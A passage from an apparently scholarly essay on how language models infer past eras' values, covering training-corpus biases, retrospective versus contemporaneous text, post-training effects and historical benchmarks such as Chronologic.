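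For 1966, such a corpus could include court rulings on segregation, but few of the novels, magazine columns and letters to the editor in which Americans said what they thought of Martin Luther King Jr. Most openly licensed accounts of those opinions, such as Wikipedia's, were written later. A model trained on this corpus might have better contemporaneous evidence about ordinary attitudes in 1896 than in 1966.

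Commercial developers are less constrained because many train on copyrighted text, which has led to lawsuits, as Kandpal and colleagues note. But most don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't tell how much mid-century writing they contain.

The way developers select text can favour later writing even where copyright doesn't. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes how a small model's developers chose from a collection of about 650,000 public-domain books dating from 1521 to 1977. They started with the newest and worked backwards until they had four billion tokens.

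Transcription is another obstacle. Most old text reaches a corpus through optical character recognition (OCR), in which software converts an image of a page into text. The Harvard books were transcribed fairly well, with an average quality score of about 88 out of 100 on two measures, though some volumes did much worse. Newspapers are harder to transcribe, which Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* attributes to dense columns, decorative typefaces and age. The letters page of a local paper is therefore more likely to be garbled than a bound volume of sermons, which skews the usable record towards people who published books.

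Garbled or old-fashioned text then has to get past quality filters. Many developers train a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, to recognise good writing. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes "quality" here as similarity to sources already known to be good, so the results depend on which examples developers choose. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced one of the corpora that Thomas and colleagues studied, reports trying several sets of examples, including one that combined Wikipedia, web pages and books and another made up of instructions and questions with answers. A filter that favours text resembling a helpful answer to a question seems unlikely to score an 1850 sermon highly.

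*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes a way to test that suspicion, originally for books in general. As a filter becomes stricter, the share of book-like text should rise if the filter detects quality and fall if it only detects web-like prose. The same test could be run with dated nineteenth-century prose in place of the books. No such measurement has been found, so the size of this effect is unknown.

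### Removing what now offends

C4 excludes every document that contains any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this rule, and their totals show that it had removed about 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Long documents were removed more often, as one would expect when a single word is enough to exclude a document. The Harvard volumes average around 230,000 tokens each, so a rule like C4's, applied to whole books, could remove a great many of them for a word or two.

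Words also change meaning. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that "bitch" was common in one set of historical newspapers and always referred to a dog or another animal. They also applied an existing classifier, trained to spot toxic language on the modern web, to older public-domain text. It tended to rate passages with many capital letters as more toxic, and it was too sensitive to words like "fear" and "army".

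Arnett and colleagues' own replacement grades passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice. The pipeline keeps mildly offensive passages with a warning attached and rewrites the worst ones in a "detoxified" form before returning them to the corpus. The goal is to make models trained on old text safer to use, which is sensible for a chatbot, but the rewriting is close to the worst possible edit for learning what people once valued. An 1890 editorial that openly defends racial hierarchy is direct evidence that some people held this view and that a newspaper was willing to print it. If a present-day model rewrites the editorial, the corpus gains a document dated 1890 with attitudes acceptable in 2024 and loses the original text, which would have corrected that false impression.

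The amount of text affected may be small. On each dimension except violence, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. But those passages matter disproportionately because they are where past and present values differ most. Cargnelutti and colleagues instead left the Harvard texts as they were and warned users about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes.

### Modernised spelling

Editors altered old texts long before language models existed. After the Bolsheviks reformed Russian spelling in 1918, publishers routinely reprinted earlier literature in the new spelling, so most readers today have never seen Pushkin or Tolstoy in the original spelling. Digital collections also adopted the new spelling. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Levchenko examined how models that learned from these modernized texts handle the originals.

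Levchenko gave eleven models 1,030 scanned pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800 and asked for exact transcriptions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36% of characters wrong, compared with more than 20% for conventional OCR programs. But the models made systematic errors, often replacing old letters with their modern equivalents. They kept the letter *ї*, which was still in use in the 1750s and faded out by 1800, in 2% to 30% of cases, depending on the model.

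Several of the same models also made the text look older than it was. They inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great abolished in his reform of 1708 to 1710, decades before these books were printed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about once per document, while Claude models almost never did. Levchenko concludes that the models treat "old" Russian as a single category and don't distinguish periods within it. This is a small-scale example of modernising error and caricature occurring in the same text.

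Levchenko attributes the modernising to the reprints, but had no access to the models' training data and admits that the link is partly an inference. Levchenko also claims that models can't learn which period a spelling belongs to unless the training text is dated, but this goes beyond the evidence. Describing the period in a Russian-language prompt clearly helped the models preserve genuine old letters, but had no statistically significant effect on the medieval ones. A specialised program that Levchenko trained on 575 corrected pages made about half as many errors as the best general model.

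Spelling helps show when and where someone wrote a text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish from before 1918, reports that printers in the Russian Empire used the ending *-cja* in 52% of the cases counted, and those in the German Empire in 7%. A modernised edition erases that difference along with other signs of age, which may make it harder for a model to connect the attitudes in the text with their period. Clean editions can also be much scarcer than machine transcriptions. The Polish corpus has only 48 million tokens of clean editions, all modernised, compared with 6.7 billion tokens of machine-transcribed print in the original spelling.

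Cleaning a text with a language model could change it further. *ProgressGym* (2024), which uses historical texts to study moral change, had a present-day model clean up passages with OCR errors while "sticking to the original content as much as possible". Levchenko's results are a reason to check how well a model follows that instruction, since a model that silently updates spelling might update wording too.

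### Measuring the retrospective share

None of this yields the number that matters most here, which is how much of the text about a given era is retrospective. No study that measures it has come to light. In principle the calculation is simple. Let $n(w,t)$ be the number of words in a corpus that someone wrote in year $w$ about year $t$. Then the retrospective share for year $t$ is

$$R(t) = \frac{\sum_{w>t} n(w,t)}{\sum_{w\ge t} n(w,t)}$$

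The sums leave out predictions, which people wrote before the year in question. To fill in the table, a researcher would sample passages from a corpus and establish when each was written and what period it refers to. Library records or bylines could supply the date of writing, and a trained classifier could estimate missing dates from the language. Dates, names and events in the passage would indicate the period it refers to. Sampling passages instead of whole documents would let the researcher count a 1970 history separately from the 1900 letter it quotes.

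People rarely mention the date when they write about their own time, so counting only explicitly dated passages overstates the retrospective share. A diarist in 1900 describes the neighbours without adding that it is 1900, while a historian of that year mentions it repeatedly. If a corpus contains 100 million words written in 1900 about life at the time and 300 million later words about that year, the true retrospective share is 75%. If a researcher counts only passages that contain an explicit date, and a tenth of the contemporaneous words qualify but all the later ones do, the estimate is 97%. To avoid this error, the researcher has to count undated writing about the author's own surroundings as being about the year it was written.

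The count should also reflect how often the model sees each document. The Pile, a corpus used to train several early open models, includes Wikipedia three times to raise the average quality of the text. Encyclopedia articles are retrospective about almost every period they cover, so tripling them raises $R(t)$ for nearly every year before Wikipedia existed.

The retrospective share probably doesn't rise steadily with distance from the present. In a corpus that added the Harvard books to a web crawl, contemporaneous text might make up a fair part of the text about the 1890s. The retrospective share would likely be higher for the 1950s, because much of the writing from that decade is still under copyright, and for the 1350s, because so little writing survives. These are guesses based on the supply of text. A high share would not by itself establish distortion, since some retrospective text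 will be as careful as Goldin's work on married women's employment.

### AI-written accounts of the past

Since late 2022, AI has been adding retrospective text to the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 onwards and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. The share has recently grown by about eight percentage points a year. Thomas and colleagues found a similar change in the training corpora FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, where a detector's estimate of AI-written text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. DCLM-Baseline ends too early to show this change.

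This could affect the remembered past. A model that has learned a smoothed history of King's popularity could write an article for a holiday website, which a crawler then collects and the next model trains on. The article adds no evidence about 1966, but it makes the smoothed version more common in the training data, so the next model is more likely to repeat it. Thousands of such articles from a few similar models would also have more mistakes in common than articles by thousands of people.

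Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to shape the style and norms of later ones. They compared pages by language, type of site and position in the web's network of links, but we can't tell from those categories how many pages concern history or whether their accounts of it are wrong. Such a loop is plausible for historical content but hasn't been demonstrated. Researchers could test for it by collecting pages written before and after 2022 about the same events, checking both sets against polls or documents from the time of the events, and training otherwise identical models on each set.

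The effect may be weaker on history than on the web at large. AI-written text is least common on the most heavily linked sites, a group that includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, where the estimate for August 2026 was 11.6%. It is also less common on government and university sites. Models can also repeat corrections as readily as errors. For example, a model that has learned from encyclopedias that the medieval belief in a flat Earth is a myth will produce more pages that contradict Irving.

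## How a model infers a period's values from texts of different dates

How much of a model's picture of 1900 comes from older text depends on how the user words the question, as well as on how much of that text is in the training corpus. If later writers produced three quarters of the corpus's words about that year, the older text's share of the picture can still be much lower or higher than a quarter.

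### A weighted average of sources

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a possible answer and $s$ a type of source, here either contemporaneous or retrospective text. A base model estimates how often $y$ follows $x$ in text like its training corpus. Any document in which $y$ follows $x$ belongs to one of the two types, so the probability splits into a sum:

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,s)$$

The weight $P(s\mid x)$ is the chance that the prompt comes from a document of type $s$, and $P(y\mid x,s)$ is how often documents of that type continue the prompt with the answer $y$. The model's answer is then an average of the answers found in the two types of document, weighted by how much the prompt resembles each type.

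This is ordinary probability theory, but the claim that a trained network behaves this way comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that a hidden "concept" shapes each training document, such as the usual format of a Wikipedia biography, and that the model infers the concept from the prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 favours "Polish" to complete "Marie Curie was", because the earlier lines suggest a list of nationalities. If the hidden concept includes the date of writing, their equation becomes the one above.

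Xie and colleagues' account is an idealisation. It assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, and that a fairly simple random process produced that text. Neuman and Coleman (2026) also point out in *The Third Ambition* that pretraining blends all the sources together, so prompting a model to use only text from one period works indirectly at best.

### How the wording changes the weights

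Write $c$ for contemporaneous text and $r$ for retrospective text. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt comes from one and not the other:

$$\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(r\mid x)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(r)} \times \frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid r)}$$

$P(c)/P(r)$ is the ratio of the two kinds of text, which is 1 to 3 in such a corpus. The last fraction compares how often such wording appears in each kind. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes prompting in the same terms. In its account, the model learns concepts during pretraining, and a prompt evokes each one according to how likely the prompt is under that concept.

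A model asked "What did Victorians believe about working wives?" draws almost entirely on retrospective text, even if its corpus also contains many Victorian letters. The past tense alone marks the question as a later writer's. Hardly anyone wrote such a sentence in Victoria's lifetime, but similar ones appear in textbooks, encyclopedias and homework forums.

Suppose a prompt begins, "Sir, I learn with regret that another of our schoolmistresses means to keep her post after her marriage." A newspaper reader in 1900 could have written that, so the model has more reason to continue it as such a reader would. The text could still be later, since historical novelists write letters like this too.

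The prompt "Answer as an American in 1900 would" names the right year, but it is a modern instruction, and the text that follows such an instruction is usually a school exercise, a role-play or a piece of fiction. This may partly explain why asking for a "Victorian" view produces stock propriety. More specific descriptions help. When Underwood and colleagues paired the questions in *Chronologic* with the wrong authors and dates, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The description therefore affects the answer, but we can't tell from this result which documents the answer depends on. Period prose in the prompt may also shift the weights less than the formula implies, since Underwood and colleagues found in 2025 that such examples did not give a present-day model's output a consistent period style.

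### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of Americans in 1900 thought a wife should not take a job if her husband could support her. Contemporaneous text expresses that view in 70% of cases, because people who held it were more likely to get into print. Retrospective text attributes the view to people of the time in 90% of cases.

A user asks what people in 1900 believed, in wording about 6.3 times as common in retrospective text as in contemporaneous text. With a supply of 1 to 3, the odds come to 1 to 19, which is a weight of 0.05 on contemporaneous text:

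$$0.05 \times 70\% + 0.95 \times 90\% = 89\%$$

Another user supplies the opening of a letter, in wording 4.5 times as common in contemporaneous text. The odds are now 3 to 2, and the weight is 0.60:

$$0.60 \times 70\% + 0.40 \times 90\% = 78\%$$

The corpus and the model are the same in both cases, but the answers differ by 11 points. If $w$ is the weight on retrospective text, the overestimate is $10 + 20w$ percentage points. Survival bias contributes the 10, and retrospective distortion contributes only the $20w$.

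The 89% is the share of answers that express the view when the user asks many times and the model's answers vary. A user who always takes the most likely answer would see disapproval every time with either wording, and might conclude that everyone in 1900 disapproved. A prompt that asks for a percentage draws instead on text that contains percentages.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model, instead of averaging, settles on the one concept that best fits the prompt and ignores the others. In this example, it would express the view 90% of the time in reply to the question and 70% of the time in reply to the letter, and a small change of wording could switch it from one rate to the other.

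*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether models average the views in their training data. The researchers chose survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans, such as supporters of different parties, differed. They used these questions to build eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and trained three small base models on them. If models simply averaged, their agreement with a group would match its share of the data.

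When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the mixture of opinions in the training. When they answered directly, they exaggerated whichever opinion was more common, even when the researchers scored the full spread of probabilities instead of the top answer. On questions that the training had not covered, the models' preferences followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and levelled off outside that range. The experiment used later training on opinions without dates, so it tests the averaging only by analogy, but it suggests that a model answering a question about 1900 without reasoning first could overstate the majority view by more than the formula predicts.

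### Why more of the same text does not help

With 100 relevant passages, chance could easily move the 89% by about three points, compared with about a third of a point with 10,000. The extra text makes the model's figure more stable but doesn't bring it closer to 60%. Similarly, pollsters can't correct for an unrepresentative list by interviewing more people from it.

The answer improves only if part of the formula changes. Developers could raise the weight of contemporaneous text by adding more of it or sampling it more often. Users could word their questions differently. Historians could lower the 90% by writing more accurate accounts, but their corrections would have to become common enough to outweigh the old version.

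### When later text gives the better answer

Under the formula, retrospective text can be more accurate than contemporaneous text. If later writers in the example had relied on careful research and attributed the view to 62% of people, with everything else unchanged, the question in modern wording would give 62.4%, very close to the truth, while the letter would give 66.8%. Giving more weight to contemporaneous text would then make the answer worse, because the people who got into print were unrepresentative and the historians had corrected for that.

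This is a serious objection to treating later text as contamination. Goldin's employment figures and the Gallup article that reports the 72% from 1936 are both retrospective. A model that has learned the article can give the figure, which is better evidence about 1936 than any number of letters continued by the model.

A capable model might also discount unreliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) put one of two meaningless tags in front of statements in a model's training data. One tag marked statements that fitted the other facts in the data, and the other marked statements that contradicted them. In further training, the model absorbed new statements more readily if they carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but grew with model size.

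Whether this would help with past values is less clear. In that experiment, "reliable" meant useful for predicting other text in the data. If a hundred websites repeat the same stereotype about 1900, each one helps a great deal in predicting the other ninety-nine, while a survey table that contradicts them helps little. A model could learn to treat the stereotype as reliable by the same process.

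Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a similar weakness in *Whose Facts Win?* when the conflicting sources were in the prompt. They gave 13 models contradictory facts about invented people and places. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

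A fixed ranking of sources would be a poor guide to 1900, since the official census was wrong about wives' work but informative about officials' attitudes. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses the general problem that a source's credibility depends on the kind of claim.

The objection is therefore strongest for well-researched questions and for the years since the mid-1930s, when polls exist. A reasoning model often can't find a table of attitudes in 1870, so it has to choose among accounts that may share a mistake. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning brought the answers back to the proportions in the data, which would remove the exaggeration but leave the 89%.

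### Telling a model to ignore what came later

One possible remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it learned about later events. Economists have studied this closely because they want to know whether a model could have forecast past growth or share prices. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that the answers of a model that has already seen the outcomes can't show whether it could have forecast them.

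Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters a model would have if trained only on text up to date $t$, and $\theta$ the parameters it has after training on everything. The researcher wants the forecast $\theta_t$ would give but can only query $\theta$. An instruction such as "use only data before 2010" changes the prompt but not $\theta$. If the model then forecasts correctly, it may have reasoned well from the earlier data or remembered the result. A wrong forecast is no more informative, since the model may have made a real error or may be imitating someone who doesn't know the result. The researcher's observations are compatible with every forecast $\theta_t$ could give, so $\theta_t$'s forecast is "non-identified".

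The same holds for training a model to forget, unless researchers can inspect what the training removed, because a model that has lost the information can give the same answers as one that still has it but has learned not to output it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, but the instruction did very little. When asked whether economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%, the model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters afterwards. For the few quarters after its training data actually ended, it was right 40% of the time.

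Instructions to ignore what happened after a given date have worked better in other tests. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. Telling the models to stop at an earlier date closed 48% of the performance gap between questions whose answers they could have learned and questions whose answers they could not. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Models trained to reason had larger remaining gaps than the others, although their written reasoning contained slightly fewer references to later events. A researcher who checked only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that these models followed the instruction better.

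Harder questions do not fully explain the gap. On the same questions from late 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, had an average squared error of 0.204, while a DeepSeek model with later training data had an error of 0.136. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also found that such prompts work in some cases but not others. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on them by adding a recall step before the answer, with the largest gains where the later knowledge was only causally related to the question. Better prompts are useful, but they don't refute the proof, because a model can seem more convincingly ignorant of later events and still know about them. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead recommends training separate models with strict cutoff dates.

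### Does the argument apply to values?

Part of the argument from finance doesn't transfer to values. Each quarter had one growth rate, which a model can memorise, but there is no official result for whether a wife ought to have worked in 1900. Researchers in finance can detect leaked knowledge because it makes a model implausibly accurate. Later knowledge about values might make a model less accurate, by leading it to modernise or caricature people, and it leaves no comparable sign.

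The central step, though, requires only that later text can change the model's answer, not that the model has memorised an outcome. In one example from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, a model trained on text up to 2007 might call the tone of an article about housing from that year optimistic, while one that has also learned about the 2008 crash might call it negative. Later text can change moral judgements at least as easily. A model asked to argue about Prohibition as an American of 1915 has learned that the country banned alcohol and then repealed the ban, and it may make supporters sound less confident than they were. Even if its argument sounds confident, the researcher can't tell whether a model without that knowledge would have argued the same way.

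How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what Americans thought in 1936 has no reason to want an uninformed model, and can check its answer against the poll. The argument is damaging when someone asks the model to judge as a person of 1936 would and treats the reply as new evidence of what such people thought. Only a few polls are available for checking such replies, and their results are the figures a model is most likely to have memorised. If a model simulating the public of 1936 disapproves of working wives in 72% of its replies, it may have inferred that rate from the writing of the period or memorised Gallup's figure.

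### What post-training adds

Post-training further changes the probabilities of the base model described so far. Neuman and Coleman describe post-training as explicitly encoding contemporary values and legal norms, and mention widely reported cases in which Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures. Grigorian and Yaghoobian go further and call modern safety filters a form of historical revisionism. They reason about what such training must do to the record of racism and empire, but did not measure its effect.

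The change is easiest to follow as a change in odds. If $\bar{y}$ is the opposite answer to $y$, post-training multiplies the odds between them by some factor $k$:

$$\frac{P'(y\mid x)}{P'(\bar{y}\mid x)} = k\,\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(\bar{y}\mid x)}$$

In an idealised version of training on human preferences, $k = e^{(r(y)-r(\bar{y}))/\beta}$, where $r$ is an answer's score based on raters' judgements and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If raters like both answers equally, $k$ is 1 and nothing changes.

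Suppose raters dislike replies that disapprove of working wives, even in a period voice, and $k$ is one quarter, which is also an invented number. In the worked example, the 89% falls to 67% and the 78% to 47%. The true figure was 60%, so the question that relied more on distorted sources now gets the more accurate answer, because two errors have partly cancelled. Anyone who tested only the finished assistant would learn nothing about either error and might conclude that the modern wording was better.

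To separate them, researchers must hold one fixed while varying the other. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the same base models and varied the post-training. After a small Llama model was trained to imitate replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Later training on human preferences usually had little effect, apparently because the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets expressed much the same values. In the formula, $k$ was close to 1.

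Post-training can change the values a model expresses, but the direction depends on the data. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Llama and Qwen models became more likely to put preferences first, while DeepSeek and Mistral models became more likely to follow the norms, so we can't assume that every assistant has picked up the same present-day values. Neither experiment included questions about the past.

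The corpus is harder to vary, because few developers train the same model twice on different text. Yakura and colleagues could not isolate its effect by comparing Talkie with GPT-5.5, since the two also differ in size, style and post-training. They note that Talkie's developers released a second model with the same architecture and training budget, trained on the modern web. *Chronologic* tests both models, including on questions about what a writer in a given setting would have said. On these questions, Talkie's base model, trained on old text, gave the authentic answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the web-trained model. After post-training, Talkie scored 23.8%.

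On that measure, the choice of corpus made a difference of 11 points and post-training a difference of one. But style strongly affects these probabilities, so the twin may have scored lower because it assigned old-fashioned sentences low probabilities, whatever opinions they expressed. Talkie's post-training may also have instilled fewer present-day norms than a commercial assistant's. A fairer test would give both twins the same post-training and ask them, before and after it, about values for which polls or other records exist.

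Even that would not keep the two influences separate for long. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs adopted its opinions, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. AI-written web pages could likewise carry norms from one model's post-training into the next model's pretraining corpus.

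## Tests of whether models can write and judge as a period would have

Nobody alive can say with authority how a writer of 1914 would have answered a new question, so researchers compare models' answers with passages that people wrote at the time. These comparisons reveal a lot about the models' prose and knowledge, but much less about whether the models have the period's values right.

### Continuing a book from 1913

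In 2025, Underwood and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o paragraphs from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. One paragraph from 1913 ended by introducing the use of cold light in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o continued with the difficulties of "wildlife and candid human photography", a phrase that sounds like a modern camera guide.

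To measure this over many passages, the researchers trained a classifier on American English from 1810 to 2009 to predict publication dates. The predicted dates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. The researchers expressed the difference between the two distributions as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. Extra examples of period prose in the prompt did not reduce GPT-4o's divergence, which was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty.

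Training worked much better. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 had a divergence of 0.006. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.002 after further training on about 2,000 passages from the right decade.

Fine-tuning had solved the problem by that measure, but a classifier that only guesses dates can rely on fairly crude signs of style, so the researchers also recruited human experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, such as Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined as full of colour. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not seen.

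Three experts judged whether individual answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. They found the task hard and often had to look things up. They did not rate the real passages in the same way, so it is unclear how far 80% falls short of the score for real prose.

A new group of experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from a period book, and tried to pick out the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Random guessing would have picked each one 25% of the time.

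The main fault in GPT-4o's answers was that they were too modern, at least in style. The results are weaker evidence about values. Some of the 250 passages did involve attitudes, such as descriptions of non-European places that include racial generalisations, but the researchers did not score these separately. An expert may have rejected an answer because of a wrong border, a modern phrase or an unusually tolerant attitude.

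### The questions in *Chronologic*

*Chronologic*, a benchmark that Underwood and colleagues released in 2026, contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The researchers started with a random selection from the Harvard library collection and removed well-known authors often quoted online. They then added books from perspectives the collection underrepresents, including works by women, a formerly enslaved man's autobiography, and books published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. To check whether models had memorised the texts, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

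Each question specifies whose answer the model should give. In one, the model must say how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, answering as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves, pointing out that they had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government and credits Macaulay, which was a real Victorian opinion but not Basu's.

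About four in ten questions in *Chronologic* are cloze questions, which ask the model to fill a gap in a passage. Another three in ten are generation questions, which ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue to suit a particular setting. The rest test knowledge, inference, and whether a model can recognise what people did not yet know. For example, one asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The right response is that there is insufficient information, because such antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

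### How the benchmark scores an answer

When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure the probability it assigns to the real answer and to each of several wrong ones. *Chronologic* reports how often the real answer gets the highest probability. It also reports a Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct result, so lower is better.

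This measurement isn't possible with most commercial models, so in the other version of the test the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares that answer with the real one without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if Claude judges it at least as good as the real one. On pairs where the researchers knew the right verdict, Claude was wrong less than 5% of the time.

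The other 346 questions, including all the generation questions, have no single right answer. Here Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model's answer with every real and wrong answer on file, in both orders. A Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, converts the wins and losses into a strength $\theta$ for each answer:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

If $\Delta$ is the answer's strength minus the average strength of the real answers, its score is

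$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\Delta)}}$$

The researchers estimated $b$ from the data but set $a$ to $\ln 9$, which gives an average real answer a score of 0.90.

One question is how a United States Army engineer in 1861 would have responded to the suggestion that rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. GPT-4o wrote that the two would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat the two weakest wrong answers but lost to the two stronger ones. It ended about 4.5 points of strength below the real answers, for a score of 0.16. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the closing remark lowered its score, because an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure how the technology would turn out.

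The researchers set the real answers at 90 to make these scores comparable with the rest of the benchmark. Otherwise, an average real answer would have scored between 33 and 65, so a model's distance from 90 is hard to interpret on its own. A check with six human judges helps by relating score gaps to readers' preferences. For every 10 points between two models' generation scores, a reader is about 5 percentage points more likely than chance to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. The researchers treat gaps of less than 11 points as too small to be significant.

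### Two rankings

When *Chronologic* scores models by probability, Talkie-1930 comes first. Its base model has a Brier score of 0.1574, close to the 0.1627 of its web-trained twin. The two models differ more in accuracy. Talkie-1930 ranked the real answer first on 39.5% of cloze questions and 44.0% of knowledge and inference questions, compared with 18.2% and 34.1% for the twin.

When the models write their own answers, the order is very different:

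| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Talkie-1930, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
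| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |

All scores run from 0 to 100. Date fidelity comes from a separate classifier and measures how well the style of a model's answers matches the intended dates.

Much of the difference between the rankings comes from general ability. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters, few by current standards, and has trouble working out what kind of answer is expected. Its base model ranked the real answer first on 39.5% of cloze questions but scored only 1.5 when it had to write the missing words. The low score on writing is therefore weak evidence of how well it knows the nineteenth century.

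The two lists also share few models, because the leading commercial models took only the writing test. Among the models that took both tests in some form, Talkie-1930 did best on generation questions in both. Its web-trained twin did not take the writing test, so the best-controlled comparison between old and modern training text is available only for the probability test.

Talkie's lead there may be partly a matter of style. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on 119 books from 1875 to 1924, a tiny fraction of Talkie's training text. This raised Qwen's cloze accuracy from 8.6% to 36.2%, nearly as high as Talkie's, but slightly lowered its score on knowledge and inference. It had apparently learned the period's style but little of what people then knew. On generation questions, Qwen rose only from 9.5% to 14.9%, well short of Talkie's 24.9%. That gap may reflect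 more than style, but Qwen is also smaller than Talkie, and the books used to fine-tune it did not cover the benchmark's first 44 years.

Present-day language models wrote many of the wrong answers, which could also give Talkie an advantage. A model trained on the web may assign these answers a higher probability than a real sentence from 1850, even when it would identify the real one if asked.

The two tests suit different purposes. Writing one convincing answer shows that a model can produce an opinion someone might have held, which could be enough for a classroom chatbot. A historian of values usually wants to know how common the opinion was, which would require the model's probabilities to match those of the period's writing. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how its probability changes with the date, country and genre given to the model.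 They think no current model is good enough for this.

Writing scores rose by 18 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and by another 28 points by GPT-5.6. In 2025 the researchers tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require training on period text from the start. They now think the first plausible historical chatbots may instead be models also trained on later text that can analyze their own anachronisms.

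### The wrong author and the wrong date

A model could score well by writing generic old-fashioned prose, regardless of who was supposed to be speaking. When GPT-5.4 answered with the authors and dates shuffled, its score fell most on generation, where the speaker matters most (from 68.0 to 54.3), and least on cloze questions (from 89.9 to 83.7).

Even so, it kept about four-fifths of its generation score while writing as the wrong person, and still scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did with the right descriptions. Much of the benchmark score must therefore come from general skill or from clues in the questions. For instance, a question about 15-inch guns and coastal forts reveals a lot about its period even when the description is wrong.

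People living in the same year often disagreed about values. If a model loses only 14 points when it answers as the wrong person, a good score is weak evidence that it can tell a colonial official's view from a nationalist's.

### Overdoing the period

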